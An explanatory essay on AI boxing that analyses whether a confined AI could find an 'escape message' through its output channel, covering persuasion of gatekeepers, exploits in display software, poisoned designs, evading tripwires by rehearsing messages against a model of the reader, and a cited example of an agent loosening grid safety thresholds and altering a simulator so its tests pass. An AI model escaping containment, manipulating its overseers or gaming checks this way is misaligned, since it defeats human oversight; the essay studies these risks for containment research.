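# Why a capable AI with any communication channel may find an escape message

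## Boxed AI and the argument in outline

AI boxing is the proposal to run a possibly dangerous artificial intelligence on an isolated computer that can affect the outside world only through channels its operators chose. Its appeal is that nobody has to settle first whether the system has good aims, because a machine with no limbs, network or radio can do little damage whatever it is trying to do. But the operators have to leave one channel open, since a machine that sends nothing out is no use to them. Choosing what to send through that channel is a kind of search. According to the best-known objection to boxing, if even a few of the possible messages would let the system escape, a system that searches well enough will send one of them.

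A boxed AI might run on a computer in a locked bunker, with no network cable and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. One wire runs to a screen in the next room, where a single reader types questions and gets text back. The AI can affect the world only through that text. If she asks how to make a cheaper battery, she can file the answer, hand it to an engineer or throw it away. She also has the key to the bunker, so she could connect the computer to the internet.

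The bunker and its cage are the box. The wire is the channel, a term that covers any path by which the system's output reaches a person or another machine, including paths nobody thought of as outputs. The woman at the screen is the gatekeeper, the person or group who reads the output and could release the system. That group can be larger than the operators suppose. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked in 2002 that under lax security a real system might get out by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone. An escape message is an output that leads to the system gaining influence its operators did not mean to give it. The obvious example is a message that gets the system released onto the internet, but a message can also lead to such influence while the machine stays in its bunker.

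An oracle is a boxed AI that is allowed only to answer questions. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, contrasts it with "genies", which try to carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on their own goals. He prefers the oracle because libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want different values in an autonomous AI, but all would want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. This agreement makes a safe oracle much easier to specify, but Armstrong says bluntly that boxing alone could never make a superintelligence safe.

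### History of the proposal

The idea of boxing an AI came out of nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described a sealed laboratory for microscopic machines, and Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains the reasoning behind it. To a device a thousandth of a millimetre across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person, and a static spark is enough to incinerate the device. A researcher could deliberately build something dangerous in such a laboratory, and only information would get out. Letting information out is harmless enough with a microscopic machine, but it is the whole difficulty with Drexler's other proposal, which was to confine machines more intelligent than people so that their owners could examine the results and use them safely.

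In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, answered Drexler directly and called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The story is persuasive, but its prisoner is the human reader, who already has a lifetime's knowledge of how people react. A machine would have to get that knowledge from somewhere, and it would have almost no chance to learn from its masters' replies. A year of its thought would take about 32 seconds of their time, in which they could barely read a paragraph.

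In 2002, Yudkowsky presented the dispute as a short dialogue. One speaker proposes keeping the AI on sealed hardware with a single link to the programmers. The other replies that a mind well beyond human level would make its keepers want to release it, because "Humans are not secure." To support this point, he played the AI in text-chat games against human gatekeepers.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers used the term "leakproof" singularity for an ideal in which AI undergoes a runaway growth in intelligence (the singularity) inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak. He thought the perfect version was impossible, or at least pointless, because anyone who watches the simulation is already taking information out of it. He also wanted to keep information about people from leaking in, so that the system would have less to work with. He still thought the approach was worthwhile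 for early and weaker systems.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay the harm. In *The AI containment problem*, an essay for general readers, he traces the question to Butler Lampson's 1973 work on confining ordinary programs. He considers secure long-term confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed the ways of controlling an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. By 2012 the two camps were therefore closer than Drexler and Vinge had been, because these defenders of boxing wanted to gain time and close off some escape routes, and did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence permanently.

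Most AI models in 2026 are widely connected to the web, software tools and their users' accounts, and developers isolate them mainly for testing. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) argued for this use of isolation in *The AGI Containment Problem*, but they also saw that developers have to choose the strength of the box before they know how strong it needs to be, because testing is how they find out what a system can do. This is now a practical problem, because in 2026 several OpenAI agents got onto the internet.

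### Three kinds of escape message

Most discussion of boxing is about persuasion. The gatekeeper reads the output, comes to believe that releasing the system is right or profitable, and releases it. Armstrong thinks altruism offers no protection, because an advanced oracle could offer to end poverty or disease as easily as it could offer a private reward. It might also exploit rivalries inside the institution that runs it. Such messages all work by getting a person to decide to release the system, which the person can refuse to do.

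Other messages target the software that handles the output, so they don't depend on the reader's decision. Even text must be processed by a program before it appears on a screen, and programs have flaws. Babcock and colleagues give the example of a system asked to produce images, whose files might carry attacks on the image-processing software that opens them. Even a gatekeeper who never gives in would be no protection against this. A simple output format and software with few flaws would help, and plain text is much easier to handle safely than images.

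An AI's answer can also do harm when somebody acts on it. For example, someone asks for a battery design, the design looks good, and engineers build it, but it does something besides store electricity. Nobody decided to release the AI, and the operators may still think it is contained. Vinge's "helpful advice" is this kind of answer, as are what Armstrong calls "poison pills", hidden faults in otherwise brilliant technology. A gatekeeper can refuse every plea for freedom and still pass such an answer along, because an oracle is there to provide answers. The defence is to check the answer before using it, which may be hard if people asked the AI because no human could work it out.

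The rules of Yudkowsky's game separate persuasion from other means of escape. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out. Accepting a complex blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device does not count, although Yudkowsky acknowledges in the rules that a real AI could obviously use one to escape. He lists this "Trojan Horse gift" as a possible variant for later. His games therefore test only persuasion, and a gatekeeper's win is no evidence about blueprints or the software behind the screen. The usual way of dividing up the problem has a similar gap. *AI Boxing*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, lists two challenges, which are preventing the system from interacting with the world and preventing it from convincing its keepers to let it out. Neither covers a harmful answer that the keepers carry into the world themselves while still refusing to release the AI.

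One danger on Armstrong's list does not involve an escape message, so the argument below does not cover it. A long run of correct and useful answers could make an oracle so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off, whatever it does.

### The five premises

Stated in full, the argument needs five claims.

1. A box that is of any use to its operators has a channel.
2. At least one output that fits through the channel is an escape message.
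3. The system prefers the outcomes that follow from escape.
4. The system can pick an escape message out from the other possible outputs.
5. It can do so before failed tries give it away.

If all five premises are true, and the system acts on its preferences, it gets out. The argument depends on every premise, so someone building a box needs to make only one of them false. But small doubts about each premise still leave a large chance of escape. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance that the system escapes at 59 per cent.

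Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, but people disagree about how wide the channel has to be. Babcock and colleagues accept that restricting a system to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from talking its way out, but this would also make it much less useful and much harder to study. People may also count too few channels, remembering the wire to the screen in the bunker but overlooking others. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered* (2022) argues that a tool for looking inside the system, or one more researcher looking, adds another path from the machine to a human mind, and that the expected harm from opening that path may exceed the value of what the researchers learn.

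The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue rejects premise 2, insisting that whatever the machine sends, "I can always just say no." He may well be right about himself. A debater who can foresee a committed opponent's every reply may still be unable to persuade him, because no argument would. Armstrong defends the premise by arguing that most people can think of three or four plausible ways out of a box, and that a superintelligence would think of better ones. This is an appeal to intuition, and a plan that sounds plausible to its inventor is still untested against a gatekeeper. But the sceptic's "no" only covers requests for release. To defeat the premise, he would also have to show that no output can exploit the display software and that no answer he would willingly accept could do harm.

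The most basic objection is to premise 3, that the system prefers the outcomes of escape. "Prefers" need not imply feelings, since a chess program prefers winning positions in the sense that it picks the moves that lead to them. Drexler (2019), who proposed the box, objects in *Reframing Superintelligence* that studies of superintelligence typically picture the AI as the mind of a rational agent pursuing its own goals, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, a 2025 essay, disputes the comparison with living things. Natural selection removes failed organisms, whereas in the training of an AI model even failed intermediate states supply information that improves the next version. If the two processes differ that much, the drives of animals are poor evidence about what a trained system will pursue.

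Babcock and colleagues argue for premise 3 without comparing AI to animals. They imagine a highly capable system whose only objective is a high score in the game Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code in the game, and a system that could do the same could set its score to the largest number the game can store, about 2.1 billion. If the computer running the game handles larger numbers than the game does, the system could score higher still by breaking out of the game, and from there it could reach the server and perhaps the internet. The system must pursue its score without limit and understand a great deal about its surroundings, but it needs no hostility or wish to be free. Babcock and colleagues say that such subgoals would arise in many motivational systems but certainly not in all. Armstrong sees the most to gain from work on an oracle's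 motivation that would make it one of the exceptions, so that premise 3 is false of the system in the box.

Premises 4 and 5 are about ability, which premise 2 does not cover. A combination lock shows the difference. Some combination opens the lock, but that doesn't help a thief who cannot tell a promising combination from a hopeless one (premise 4). If three wrong entries set off an alarm, the thief must also succeed within three tries (premise 5). For premise 4, Armstrong again relies on intuition, asking readers to think of the oracle as a committee of extremely clever and convincing people who work together perfectly at high speed. To counter premise 5, Babcock and colleagues call for an alarm in the form of "tripwires", automatic checks that halt the system and alert its developers when it starts to probe parts of its surroundings that it should leave alone. Because tripwires respond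 to what the system does, they are much less useful against a system that works out its message in advance, by modelling the reader, and sends nothing suspicious until it has a message that it expects to succeed.

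## How rare an escape message can be and still be found

Premise 2 requires only one escape message to exist, so it can be true even if escape messages are extremely rare. Rarity is a bigger problem for premise 4, which says that the system can pick one out. How big a problem depends on how many candidates the system can consider and whether it can search better than chance.

### Counting messages and candidates

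A channel that carries b bits allows N = 2ᵇ different messages, because each extra bit doubles the number. The escape fraction, p, is the share of those messages that are escape messages, so there are N × p escape messages. A 20-bit channel allows about a million messages, so if p is one in 100,000, there are about ten escape messages.

Suppose the system draws candidate messages at random, and each draw has probability p of being an escape message. The chance that n draws all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one escape message is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For any small p, this is about 63 per cent when n = 1/p and about 95 per cent when n = 3/p. The number of possible messages, N, does not appear in the formula, so doubling it makes the search no harder if the number of escape messages also doubles.

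Drawing an escape message only helps a system that recognises it. The system can test a candidate against its own model of the reader (a rehearsed try) or send the message and see what happens (a live try). The gatekeeper sees every live try and can react to it, so the system won't get a trillion of them. A search on that scale has to consist of rehearsed tries, so errors in the system's model of the reader can make the result wrong.

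People who study optimisation often count this kind of selection in bits. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed finding the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm of one over that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an agent gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the agent has applied 2 bits. A result that would take a million random tries counts as 19.9 bits, according to *How to measure optimisation power*.

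Choosing the best of n random candidates applies slightly less than log₂(n) bits of selection. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on how far this choice can shift a system's outputs from what it would otherwise produce. The limit is log(n) − (n − 1)/n in natural logarithms. For a trillion candidates, this is 38.4 bits, compared with 39.9 for log₂(n).

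Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay complained that his measure leaves out the number of trials. The complaint is fair, since the measure depends only on how rare the message is. A system that finds a one-in-a-trillion message scores 39.9 bits whether it tried a trillion candidates or wrote the message on its first attempt.

### A channel of 40 characters

One public proposal for a careful box lets the AI send only 40 characters at a time, using 27 symbols (the letters a to z and the space). Several gatekeepers read every message, and the AI goes free only if all of them agree to hand over their keys. There are 27⁴⁰ possible messages, or about 1.8 × 10⁵⁷, so each message can carry at most about 190 bits.

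Suppose that one message in a trillion is an escape message, so p = 10⁻¹². About 1.8 × 10⁴⁵ escape messages then exist, but a sender with no aim would almost never hit one. If it sent a random message every second for a century, its chance of ever sending an escape message would be about 0.3 per cent. A sender that can recognise success before it sends anything is in a different position:

| Candidates considered | Bits of selection | Chance that at least one is an escape message |
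|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 million | 19.9 | 1 in a million |
| 1 billion | 29.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 trillion | 39.9 | 63% |
| 3 trillion | 41.4 | 95% |

Whether a trillion tests is a lot depends on how much computer time each one takes. If a computer takes one second to test a candidate message against a model of the reader, a trillion tests would take one machine about 32,000 years, or a million machines about 12 days.

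Nobody knows the real value of p for any channel. One in a trillion is only an illustration, and it is probably far too high for strings of random letters. Forty characters hold about seven English words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁸ sequences of seven words, most of them meaningless. There are 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ possible forty-character strings, so if an escape message has to consist of English words, p can't be much above 6 × 10⁻³⁰. A system that drew letters at random and tested a billion strings a second would need more than five trillion years to have a good chance of finding one.

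No sensible system would search like that. One that combines words instead of letters skips almost all the gibberish, and one that writes grammatical sentences skips most of the rest. How long a search takes therefore depends on the share of escape messages among the candidates the system would consider. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about baselines when he says that a solution that is obvious to humans doesn't seem improbable to them, although a chimpanzee or a snail might find it very hard to hit upon.

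The number of gatekeepers also affects p. If one message in 10,000 would win over any given gatekeeper, and three gatekeepers reacted independently, one message in a trillion would win over all three. Real people don't react independently, since a message that convinces one careful reader is more likely than average to convince the next. Extra gatekeepers therefore reduce p by less than they would if their reactions were independent, and they don't protect against an answer that causes harm when somebody uses it.

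A 5-bit channel allows only 32 messages. With the same p, the expected number of escape messages is 32 × 10⁻¹², or about three in a hundred billion. Almost certainly none exists, so premise 2 is false and more searching won't help. Garrabrant's *Optimization Amplifies* (2018) gives a similar example about numbers. Written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5, the number 82,000 consists entirely of 0s and 1s. In 2018 nobody knew whether any number above 1 did so in every base from 2 to 6. A commenter pointed out that if there isn't one, building a superintelligence won't change that.

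With p fixed at one in a trillion, the expected number of escape messages reaches one at about 40 bits, or between eight and nine characters. But p can vary with length and circumstances. Suppose the 32 possible 5-bit messages are the serial numbers of 32 designs, and engineers have promised to build whichever one the AI names. If one of the designs is dangerous, p is 1/32, and 5 bits are enough. A short message can have a large effect when people have decided in advance to act on it. A reader who would never hand over a key after reading 40 characters might do so after 40 pages, so p may also rise with length. Multiplying a guessed p by the number of messages therefore gives a useful answer only for a particular reader, question and length.

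### Average-case and worst-case safety

The arithmetic so far assumes that the system has to search for an escape message. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses a simpler model in which it doesn't. A person asks a question, and the oracle chooses one output from the list o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e. The ordinary outputs, o₁ to oₙ, end the episode. The output e frees the oracle and earns it the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle chooses e. It makes no difference whether e is one of 32 outputs or one of 10⁵⁷, because the oracle picks the output with the highest reward instead of drawing at random.

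This model assumes premises 2 to 5, which make up most of the argument: an escape message exists, the oracle wants to escape, it knows which output will work, and it succeeds on the first try. Armstrong and O'Rourke say they made these assumptions pessimistic on purpose, because a design that is safe with an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle should also be safe with a weaker one. The model is therefore useful for testing designs such as their low-bandwidth oracle, which may send only messages shorter than the shortest dangerous one, but it is not evidence that a real system could find e.

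The model does illustrate the difference between average-case and worst-case safety. A channel is safe on average if a typical message does no harm, and safe in the worst case if even the most dangerous message does none. The average is what matters when the sender has no aim, but it is irrelevant for a sender that wants to escape and knows how, since that sender will never send a typical message.

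Garrabrant shows how quickly selection takes a system from the average to the extreme. A number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 will exceed 4 only about 0.003 per cent of the time. (Garrabrant's figure is 0.006 per cent, which also counts draws below −4.) But if someone draws a million such numbers and keeps the largest, it will exceed 4 practically every time.

Another of Garrabrant's examples is more worrying for anyone who tests a box with a weak system before putting a strong one inside. In it, a searcher looks through random numbers between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. A weak searcher with only ten numbers picks one near 0 about as often as one near 1, and the results look much the same if the target changes to the number furthest from 0.501. A strong searcher with an enormous supply of numbers almost always picks one very close to 1 under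 the first rule and one very close to 0 under the second. A difference in aims that was too small to notice in the weak searcher determines what the strong one does.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a formal version of the contrast, with conditions under which catastrophe results from an agent's competence. Its baseline is an "uninformed" policy, meaning behaviour that contains no information about the surroundings or about what the designer wants. A typical case is an untrained neural network controlling a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. Another example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will hardly ever get a change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. But a very capable agent that aims to minimise the number of recorded outages might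 loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

Uninformed behaviour is harmless here partly by definition. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic only if it falls below a threshold, which they set no higher than what the best uninformed policy achieves. The definition still fits a boxed AI well, since an AI that typed random letters would be as safe as any machine could be, but useless to its operators.

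The formula also limits the risk from selection that falls between random typing and unlimited search. The chance that n random candidates include an escape message is at most n × p, so a system that sends the best of 1,000 random candidates is at most 1,000 times as likely to send an escape message as one that sends the first candidate it draws. If p is one in a trillion, the chance is at most one in a billion. Marklund and colleagues prove a loosely similar result, that under a mild condition a sufficiently constrained agent with a suitable objective does better than the uninformed baseline. Operators can therefore get some use out of a system that selects weakly. But the limit only holds if the candidates come from a source with a known small p, and a system that writes good English sentences already produces text very different from random letters.

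Testing can't easily supply that knowledge. If the operators test 10,000 randomly chosen messages on volunteers and all are harmless, they can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 3 in 10,000. To be equally confident that p is below one in a trillion, they would need about three trillion harmless trials. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes the same problem with the roles reversed, where people search for inputs that make an AI behave catastrophically. A team of testers may find no such input, and someone with more resources may later find one.

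### Existence and findability

An escape message may exist but be too rare to find. Cryptography depends on this kind of rarity, since attackers know that a correct key exists but can't check enough strings to find it. AQtive Guard's *Cryptographic keylengths* describes 128 bits as the modern minimum for security. A 128-bit key is one string among 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a machine that checked a billion keys a second would take about 10²² years to try them all.

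The 128-bit key is safe because an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. A guess with 127 bits right produces the same sort of gibberish as one with every bit wrong. If the attacker could check each bit separately, 128 tries would be enough. Similarly, a searcher who could check each character in the 40-character channel separately would need at most 27 × 40 = 1,080 tries, instead of about 10⁵⁷.

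Language is somewhere between the silent lock and the clicking one. Readers can be bored, curious or half convinced, so a draft that interests the reader a little is a better starting point than a random string. A system can keep what works and vary the rest. But partial success doesn't always lead to complete success. Gyges makes this point about evolution in *Counting Arguments and AI*, where evolution can climb a smooth slope but gets stuck at a cliff. An AI would face the same problem with a gatekeeper who enjoys every conversation but never considers opening the door.

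How much a search space helps also depends on who is searching it. In the discussion under his essay, Yudkowsky remarked that one kind of search might get stuck where another would succeed immediately. There is a recent example from cryptography. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. The statement doesn't name the affected algorithms, and it says the newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected, so it doesn't imply that every cipher will fall. But it does mean that when a near miss seems to give no hint, sometimes people just haven't found the hint yet.

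The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt argues that a superintelligent program can exist without a search ever finding it, an argument that applies to messages only by analogy. Husfeldt (2015), in *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The monster in Turing's library"), imagines a library that contains every possible computer program. He accepts that one of them must describe a mind far beyond any human's, since it would be smug to suppose that evolution on Earth had already produced the best possible one. But he calls it a fallacy to conclude that a computer searching the library would find that program sooner or later. A computer that had examined a billion programs a second since the Big Bang would not yet have finished the ones that are 13 characters long, and a program that only prints "Hello, world!" takes 23.

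*The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), by the mathematician Olle Häggström, discusses the essay sympathetically but disagrees with it. Häggström borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of the interesting items in such a library as "Vast but Vanishing". They outnumber the particles in the observable universe, yet they make up so small a share of the library that nobody would ever find one by chance. Häggström agrees that this would settle the matter if the library had no structure. But without structure, people could not write useful programs, and evolution could not have found working organisms among all the possible strings of DNA.

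Husfeldt had conceded that evolution followed some path to the human brain. But he wrote that people don't know how to recognise such a path or follow it efficiently, and that for many computational problems nobody knows anything much better than exhaustive search. He thought machine learning an unlikely way forward. Häggström agreed with him about the arithmetic but thought the library gives searchers more guidance, so that they could imitate evolution and also use their own intelligence to make larger jumps.

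Husfeldt's objection applies to escape messages only if the escape fraction p is so small that 1/p candidates are too many to test, and nothing steers the search towards the few that work. If p is one in a trillion, the objection fails, because the system would need to test only about a trillion messages, a tiny fraction of the library. The objection succeeds if p is 10⁻⁴⁰ and finding near misses doesn't help the system find a message that works, even though about 10¹⁷ of the possible 40-character messages would still be escape messages.

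Gyges also criticizes arguments from the size of a space more generally. In a 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues argue that no machine can learn to converse like a human, partly because even a 15-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that no algorithm would ever produce, and that the same reasoning would rule out the autocorrect on a phone. The huge number of possible messages is therefore a poor reason to think either that a boxed AI couldn't find the right one or that a right one exists. On the second point, Gyges objects to the claim that a property must turn up somewhere among all possible minds because there are so many chances. The parallel claim about messages would be that some string among 10⁵⁷ must open the box, but all of them fail if the gatekeeper has thrown away the key and nobody will act on the output.

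Recent events contradict Husfeldt's view of how well machine learning can search. He imagined asking a program in his library to prove the Riemann hypothesis, among other things, when it was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers. Exhaustive search could not have produced even the first few lines, but a learned system, working with a mathematician, found this extremely rare string in a space too large to search exhaustively.

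A searcher for proofs does have a great advantage over a boxed AI looking for an escape message, because a proof-checker gives a definite verdict on any number of attempts without the risk of raising suspicion. The boxed AI has to test messages on its own model of the gatekeeper, and a message that works on the model may fail on the real gatekeeper.

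## Whether the system can tell which message will work

A boxed AI can reliably find out whether a message works by sending it to the gatekeeper, but she will see the attempt. If it instead rehearses messages on its own model of her, she sees nothing, and the results are only as reliable as that model.

### Two ways to guess a password

Password thieves have a similar choice. They can type guesses into a login page, where the site counts them. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) require a site to disable a password after at most 100 failed attempts in a row (chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*). A hundred guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose the limit to balance that kind of risk against the trouble of restoring locked accounts.

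A thief can also steal the site's password file, which holds a scrambled version of each password. Scrambling a password is easy but reversing it is very hard, so the thief scrambles one guess after another on his own computer until a result matches one in the file. The site can't see the failed guesses or limit their number. NIST tells sites to make the scrambling slow so that each guess takes longer, but a thief with enough computers can still make a great many.

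Rehearsing messages in advance is like guessing passwords against a stolen password file, where only computing time limits the number of tries. Trying them on the gatekeeper is like guessing at a login page, except that the gatekeeper may allow far fewer attempts than a website would and may switch the machine off after one clumsy message.

The thief can test guesses exactly against the stolen file, because a guess that matches it will also open the account. The AI can't test its messages this way because it has no copy of the gatekeeper, only a model built from what it knows about her and about people in general.

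### What a small error rate does

Suppose one message in a million would work on the gatekeeper. Every message that would work passes the AI's internal test, but so does one in a thousand of those that would fail. If the AI tests a million candidates, then on average one message that would work and about 1,000 that would fail will pass. The AI can't tell which is which, so if it sends one of them, its chance of success is about 0.1 per cent.

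A one-in-a-thousand chance of success is a thousand times better than the chance with a random message, but more searching won't improve it. If the AI tests a billion candidates, about 1,000 real escape messages will pass along with a million false ones, the same ratio as before. If p is the share of messages that work and f is the share of failures that the test wrongly passes, a message that passes has about a p/(p + f) chance of working, however many candidates the AI tests. For an even chance, f has to be as small as p, so the test can wrongly pass only one failure in a million.

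| Failing messages that the test wrongly passes | False passes for each real one | Chance that a live try works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |

The rarer escape messages are, the more accurate the AI's test for them has to be. If only one message in a trillion works, a message that passes the test has an even chance of working only if the test wrongly passes just one in a trillion of the messages that don't work. A search of a trillion candidates would probably include a real escape message, but this helps the AI little if it can't tell which one it is.

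More live tries would help the AI if the gatekeeper allowed them. If each try has a 0.1 per cent chance of working, three tries give the AI a 0.3 per cent chance. With 100 tries, its chance would be about 10 per cent, and it would need about 700 for an even chance.

A second internal test could help much more. If it also made one mistake in a thousand, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, only one failing message in a million would pass both. But running the same test twice repeats the same mistakes, and two models of the gatekeeper built from the same knowledge will probably share many errors.

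### The optimizer's curse

A model of a reader would probably give each message a rating rather than a pass or a fail, and the AI would send the highest-rated message. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose this way should expect disappointment, even if their estimates are right on average. In their illustration, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, because choosing the highest estimate selects the largest positive error.

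The effect grows with the number of options. With 30 worthless options, the highest-rated one looks about 2 standard deviations better than it is, and with a million, about 4.9. This helps operators who are trying to contain an AI, because the more messages it searches, the more its top choice is likely to depend on mistakes about the reader.

The effect is weaker if one option is much better than the rest. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler replaced some faulty simulation results but confirmed that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. The effect would therefore be strongest for an AI choosing among messages that are all almost certain to fail.

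Searching through more messages can still help despite the curse. Suppose the true effectiveness of messages follows a bell curve, only the top one in a million are effective enough to work, and the errors in the AI's ratings follow an equally wide bell curve. If the AI sends the top-rated message out of a million, about half of that message's apparent lead over the average is error, and it has about a 4 per cent chance of working. That chance rises to about 27 per cent for the top-rated message out of a billion, and about 65 per cent out of a trillion. More searching helps here, unlike in the pass-or-fail example, because very large errors are as rare as very good messages. Nobody knows whether an AI's errors about a person would follow such a curve. If it sometimes misjudges people wildly, a larger search may mostly find messages it has wildly overrated.

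An AI could also correct for the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a Bayesian method that starts from how good such options usually are and marks down the most uncertain estimates the most. This would steer the AI towards messages whose effects it understands well, though it can't turn a bad message into a good one. It would also give the AI a realistic idea of its chances. An AI that put its chances at 0.1 per cent might decide to send nothing suspicious, keep answering questions about batteries and learn more about the reader from her replies. Those ordinary answers don't use up her patience, because they aren't live tries.

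### How good the model could be

The best-known argument for expecting an AI to have a very good model of the people it talks to is Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), which puts humans in the position of the boxed AI. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. They stop after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits, and the next instalment comes ten years later. From a few such instalments, people work out much of the physics of the aliens' world. Much later, they realize that the aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock", and conclude that the aliens are not very bright. They make guesses about the aliens' evolution and psychology, and plan how to talk their way out while pretending to be stupid, which the aliens never suspect.

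Yudkowsky accepts that a given amount of data limits what anyone can infer from it, but he argues that this limit is far beyond what people achieve. At best, each bit rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could single out one kind of reader among a million. A page of the gatekeeper's typing contains far more than 20 bits.

He also notes that a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with, an exception that matters a great deal for boxing. A thousand questions about batteries may reveal how much chemistry the gatekeeper knows but very little about what would make her hand over a key. The people in the story also start with thousands of years of science and have years to think about each instalment. Even with these advantages, they need live contact as well as deduction to learn how to persuade the senders. Before they ask for internet access, they spend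 what the senders experience as half an hour learning about the senders' psychology in conversation.

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, however, argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence. Small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather. Beyond about ten days, a detailed weather simulation is less accurate than the historical averages for the place and season. Better measurements extend the forecast only slightly, because each additional day requires multiplying their precision again.

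Brains are sometimes chaotic as well. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects experiments in which nerve cells switched between chaotic and regular behaviour. In rabbits, the cells that process smells normally fire chaotically but settle into a regular pattern when the rabbit meets a smell it has learned. A companion page, *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), applies this to persuasion. A superintelligence might try to simulate a person's brain, test many prompts on the simulation and use the best one. But where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible simulation would stop matching it within about a second. If simulating a person is impossible, the AI would have to use rules of thumb about how people behave, as humans do. AI Impacts also points out that by 2023 nobody had simulated the worm *C. elegans* accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour, although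 it has only 302 neurons and scientists had known all their connections since 1986.

This is a good argument against exact simulation, but finding an escape message may not require exact simulation. We can safely predict that a shopkeeper will take the next customer's money, even though nobody can predict the exact words of his greeting. AI Impacts agrees that people can predict some human behaviour long in advance. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, since humans also live in a chaotic world and still plan. It adds that people can sometimes control what they can't predict. For instance, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast vibration will hold it upright.

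A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly noted that expert pinball players can't predict a long series of bounces, so they try to keep the ball where they can correct its course. An AI in a long conversation could likewise adjust to each reply. But it would have to send messages that the gatekeeper reads, and a rule of one answer per question, with no follow-up, would remove most of the opportunity. AI Impacts argues that complete control of a brain would require inputs more than once a second, some of them inside the brain itself. A text channel can't provide such inputs, but to escape, an AI needs only one decision from the gatekeeper.

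Chaos would still limit how certain the AI could be. If the gatekeeper's reaction to a borderline message depends on unpredictable activity in her brain, the AI might estimate a 30 per cent chance of success even with a perfect model of her, and more rehearsal would not raise that chance. To be more certain, the AI would have to find a message that works whatever state she is in, and such messages must be rarer than those that work only in some states.

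The difficulty of modelling a reader mainly protects against persuasion, because some escape messages don't depend on predicting a person's decision to release the AI. A message might instead exploit a flaw in the program that displays it. That program usually does the same thing each time it receives the same input, so an AI with an exact copy could test messages on it almost as reliably as a thief can test passwords. If the message is a faulty battery design, the AI needs to predict only that engineers will build something that passes their checks.

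### Measurements of how well AI predicts individuals

Researchers have recently measured how well language models predict particular people, mostly hoping to make surveys cheaper. They build "digital twins" by giving a language model a lot of information about someone and asking it to answer new questions as that person would.

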